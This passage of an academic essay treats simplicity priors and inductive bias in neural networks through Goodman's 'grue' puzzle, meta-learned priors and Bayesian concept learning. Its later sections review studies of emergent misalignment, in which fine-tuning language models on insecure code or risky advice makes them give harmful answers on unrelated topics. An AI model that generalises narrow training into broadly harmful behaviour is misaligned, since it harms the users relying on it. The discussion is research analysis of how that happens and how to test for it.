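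Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several explanations of why a network's preferences might fit real data. One is that the world itself is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. The success of machine learning might be evidence for this claim, but the claim would then need further support before it could explain that success. People may also create some of the simplicity when they select, sort and label the data. A more modest approach is to study one domain at a time. They cite Batterman and Woodward (2025), who argue that natural images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are good at exploiting.

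They also cite work by Teney and co-authors, who consider ReLU networks nearly optimal for classifying images but less suitable for tasks such as learning from tables of data. If this is right, the same preference helps with some kinds of data and hurts with others.

Counting parameters is not a neutral measure of simplicity either. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of the curves sin(αx), which have only one parameter, α. For any number of points, we can choose their positions so that, however we then divide them into two groups, some value of α separates the groups. The formula is short because all the information about the division is in the digits of α.

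### Measuring the learner's preferences first

To predict which concept a learner will acquire, we need only a description of the learner, so the best answer to Goodman for this purpose is to measure the learner's preferences first. We would need an argument about the world only if we also wanted to explain why those preferences lead to correct answers.

Researchers have measured P(f) in untrained networks, measured separate learning curves for colour and shape, and tested fitted sets of logical words on new sequences of examples. In each case, they could not change the language after seeing the results they were trying to predict.

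Sterkenburg's criticism of the Boolean network studies doesn't undermine measurements of this kind either. He accepts that the resemblance between a network's prior and Lempel–Ziv complexity is interesting and possibly significant, but he objects to treating Lempel–Ziv complexity as a substitute for a universal prior. Any prediction method that a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's under some choice of universal language and limits on computing time. Knowing that a network is such an approximation therefore doesn't help predict what it will learn, but the measured values of P(f) rule out a great deal.

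A preference measured in one network may not hold for another architecture, another way of encoding the inputs, or the same network after more training.

Goodman's answer to his puzzle also relied on the learner's history. He argued that people extend "green" to new cases because they have successfully used "green", and other words for the same objects, in many past predictions. He called this entrenchment. A learner's past can change which concepts are simple for it, and researchers can now control a neural network's earlier training.

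### Giving a network a prior for short rules

Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, tried to give a network the preference for short logical rules that Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues had built into their Rational Rules model. They drew 10,000 concepts from the model's grammar, which produces short rules more often than long ones. For each concept, they labelled up to 20 examples, each an object with four yes-or-no features, and flipped some labels at random to represent exceptions.

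They then used meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. The network starts from a shared set of weights and takes a gradient step on the examples of one concept. The researchers then measure its error on all 16 possible objects and adjust the starting weights to reduce that error. After they repeat this for thousands of concepts, a little training from the starting weights leads the network to the kinds of rule that the grammar favours.

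On Medin and Schaffer's category of nine labelled objects, the prior-trained network's answers explained 95% of the variance in people's answers, compared with 98% for Rational Rules. A network with the same architecture but random starting weights explained none of it, because it gave every object a 52% chance of membership. The ability to learn this category quickly therefore came from the earlier training, not the architecture. Because the network with random starting weights had not learned even the nine examples, the comparison does not show which rule it would have learned with more training.

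The prior-trained network also reproduced the order of difficulty of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's six category types, including the reversal of types II and III that Rational Rules predicts when it allows many exceptions.

The agreement did not hold on McKinley and Nosofsky's task, in which the first two features predict the category fairly reliably and a match between the third and fourth predicts it perfectly. The table shows the average probability of calling an object a member of the category at the end of learning. The two models assume that exceptions are rare.

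| Objects | People | Rational Rules | Prior-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members seen in training | 96% | 100% | 97% |
| New objects whose third and fourth features match | 65% | 56% | 29% |
| New objects whose third and fourth features differ | 32% | 44% | 65% |

The network learned the training objects as well as people did, but its answers leaned the opposite way from theirs on all eight new objects. People had mostly moved to the matching rule, while the network still relied partly on the first two features. Marinescu and colleagues report that the network explained 56% of the variance in people's answers, but that figure includes the training objects, which hides the disagreement on the new ones. The earlier training gave the network some of the intended prior, but not enough to predict which concept it would learn here.

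McCoy and Griffiths had developed the method for language learning and published the full work in 2025. Their symbolic prior was over formal languages, and the trained network could learn a new formal language from relatively few examples.

### Learning from artificial languages

A prior can also come from artificial data that resemble real data only in their general statistics. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, October 2026) describes a transformer with 300 million weights trained on 150 billion bytes without any real text. A different random program generated each training sequence. Each program has a few dozen connected units that update their states based on one another, and the states of eight units determine the next byte. Some units change only every few steps, which creates patterns over longer distances.

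No program recurs, so memorising one would not help. The transformer has to infer from the bytes so far what kind of program is producing them, and an ideal solution would be a Bayesian average over all the programs the generator can produce.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then gave the transformer Wikipedia text in six languages without changing its weights. Its loss fell from 8 bits per byte, the rate for random guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes of context. Any method that adapts to repeated patterns would achieve part of that fall, so a comparison with ordinary compression is more informative. On source code, the transformer needed 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for PPMd, a strong general-purpose compressor. On DNA, the transformer needed 1.94 and PPMd needed 2.09.

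This transformer's results on number sequences show how far its language is from Kolmogorov complexity. After a million symbols, it needed only 0.04 bits per symbol to encode the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, which follows a simple rule about pairs of adjacent 1s in binary numbers. The binary digits of π also have a very short program, but the transformer still needed 1.00 bit for each, the same as for coin tosses.

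The researchers chose the generator settings for training according to how well the resulting models transferred to natural language. Real text therefore influenced the artificial prior, although the final model never trained on any.

### Hypotheses written in English

Tenenbaum chose the 5,083 hypotheses of his number game by hand. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, replaced them with sentences. Given a few example numbers, a language model generates up to 100 descriptions, such as "powers of two", and translates each into Python code that lists the numbers the description covers. Ellis then applies Bayes' rule to the descriptions, with the same size principle and averaging as Tenenbaum.

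In one version, the prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the sentence, so a concept has a low description length if its sentence is short and uses familiar phrases. "Green" would have a much lower description length than "grue" because people often write about green things. In the other version, Ellis fitted the prior to human judgments, using 384 numerical features of each sentence.

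The first prior fitted the judgments of Tenenbaum's eight participants fairly well, and the second very closely. When Ellis wrote the hypotheses in Python instead of English, the fit was significantly worse, even with a prior fitted to the human data. English and Python can express the same sets of numbers, so this is direct evidence that the choice of language affects the prediction. We can't attribute the whole difference to the prior, though, because a model that writes Python may also propose different concepts.

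Ellis left out each judgment when fitting the parameters used to predict it, but judgments about other numbers, given the same examples, could still influence the prior. The close fit is therefore weaker evidence than an accurate prediction for an entirely new set of examples would be.

### Emergent misalignment as a choice between two rules

The same issue arises when developers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and co-authors reported that fine-tuning models to write insecure code also made them give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Others have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports.

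A model fine-tuned on insecure code could learn at least two rules. The narrow rule is to write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before. The broad rule is to be harmful in general. If every training example is a request for code, both rules fit, much as the equal-count and nested rules both fitted the bracket strings. The size principle doesn't favour the narrow rule, because fine-tuning usually scores only the model's answers, not the choice of questions.

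A complexity account attributes the result to earlier training. A model trained on large amounts of human text may already represent harmful behaviour compactly, so that a small change makes the model harmful everywhere. The narrow rule needs the same change plus a condition that limits the harm to code. On this account, the broad rule is simpler given the model's earlier training, even if both rules would be complex for an untrained network.

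Suppose, with invented numbers, that the broad rule takes 200 extra bits to specify and the narrow rule takes 260. Harmful code alone leaves the odds at 2^60 to 1 in favour of the broad rule. If each harmless answer on another topic takes 6 more bits to encode under the broad rule than under the narrow one, ten such answers make the two rules equally probable, and any further ones favour the narrow rule.

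Without a measurement, this explanation could fit either result, just as either "green" or "grue" can be treated as the simpler concept. If the models had stayed harmless outside code, someone could have said that the narrow rule was simpler because it changes less behaviour. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure how much the original model must learn to adopt each rule, before looking at the result of fine-tuning on ambiguous data. They could train one copy on data that only the broad rule fits, with harmful answers on every topic, and another on data that only the narrow rule fits, with harmful code and harmless answers elsewhere. Each copy's excess prequential code length would then estimate how much it had to learn.

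Repeating this for several models and datasets would test whether misalignment spreads furthest where the broad rule has the largest advantage. A stronger test would change the earlier training so that the narrow rule is shorter to encode than the broad one, then check whether the outcome reverses. The measurements would have to use answers of similar content and length, since otherwise the code lengths would include differences unrelated to the two rules.

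### Similarity to the training data

Soligo and co-authors argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task, as the complexity account predicts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites their study but proposes a different explanation, in which harmful behaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training data.

They measured the resemblance in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. For each of 822 questions from a public chatbot site, they measured the distance between the model's internal activity and its average activity on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model rate how harmful its answers were, from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so questions further from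 the training data tended to get less harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

This is closer to an independent measurement than the complexity account usually has, but it has weaknesses. The researchers averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise and tends to raise correlations. For each model, they also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers. The automatic ratings correlated with the human ones at only about 0.6.

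Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data, rewriting advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. The code versions produced less misalignment in every model and dataset they tested, with an average drop of 52.5%. An account that considers only the meaning of the training data, such as "the model learns to be harmful", does not predict this difference.

They also found little evidence that a single internal change underlies all cases of emergent misalignment. In one model, the directions of internal activity associated with misalignment were similar for training on medical advice and training on financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical), but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised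 it to 15.3%. If a single broad concept were the simplest solution for all these datasets, the networks should have represented it in more similar ways.

These results count against a single fixed rule to be harmful everywhere, but they are compatible with a Bayesian learner that averages over rules of different breadth, since such averaging also makes judgments weaken with distance in the number game. Similarity and complexity are not fully separate here, because the distances come from representations the model learned in pretraining, which therefore helps determine which questions count as similar.

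When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers varied widely but correlated only weakly with distance (about −0.1). A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's earlier answers correlated more strongly with harmfulness (0.53 to 0.75). Because the fit used answers from after fine-tuning, this direction could not have predicted the misalignment in advance.

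### Sensitivity to answer length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how stable the effect is by fine-tuning the 14-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on alternating sets of risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model misaligned, as in earlier studies. Safe advice then seemed to reverse this within 40 examples, and a second round of risky advice had little effect.

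This apparent resistance came largely from the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again. They also found no consistent connection between the model's behaviour and the sudden changes in the weights that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment.

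Rao and colleagues conclude that existing demonstrations may exaggerate how robust emergent misalignment is, not that it is absent. Their evidence comes from one base model, mostly one kind of advice, and eight test questions with 50 answers each.

The length effect matters for the complexity account because the two sets of answers differed in more than harmfulness. A network could have learned a rule that depends partly on length, which a comparison of only "broad" and "narrow" misalignment would miss. Rao and colleagues did not establish that the model used such a rule. But a test that measures the complexity of the broad and narrow rules would also have to cover rules based on length and format, since any of these could be simpler for a pretrained model than the broad or narrow rule.
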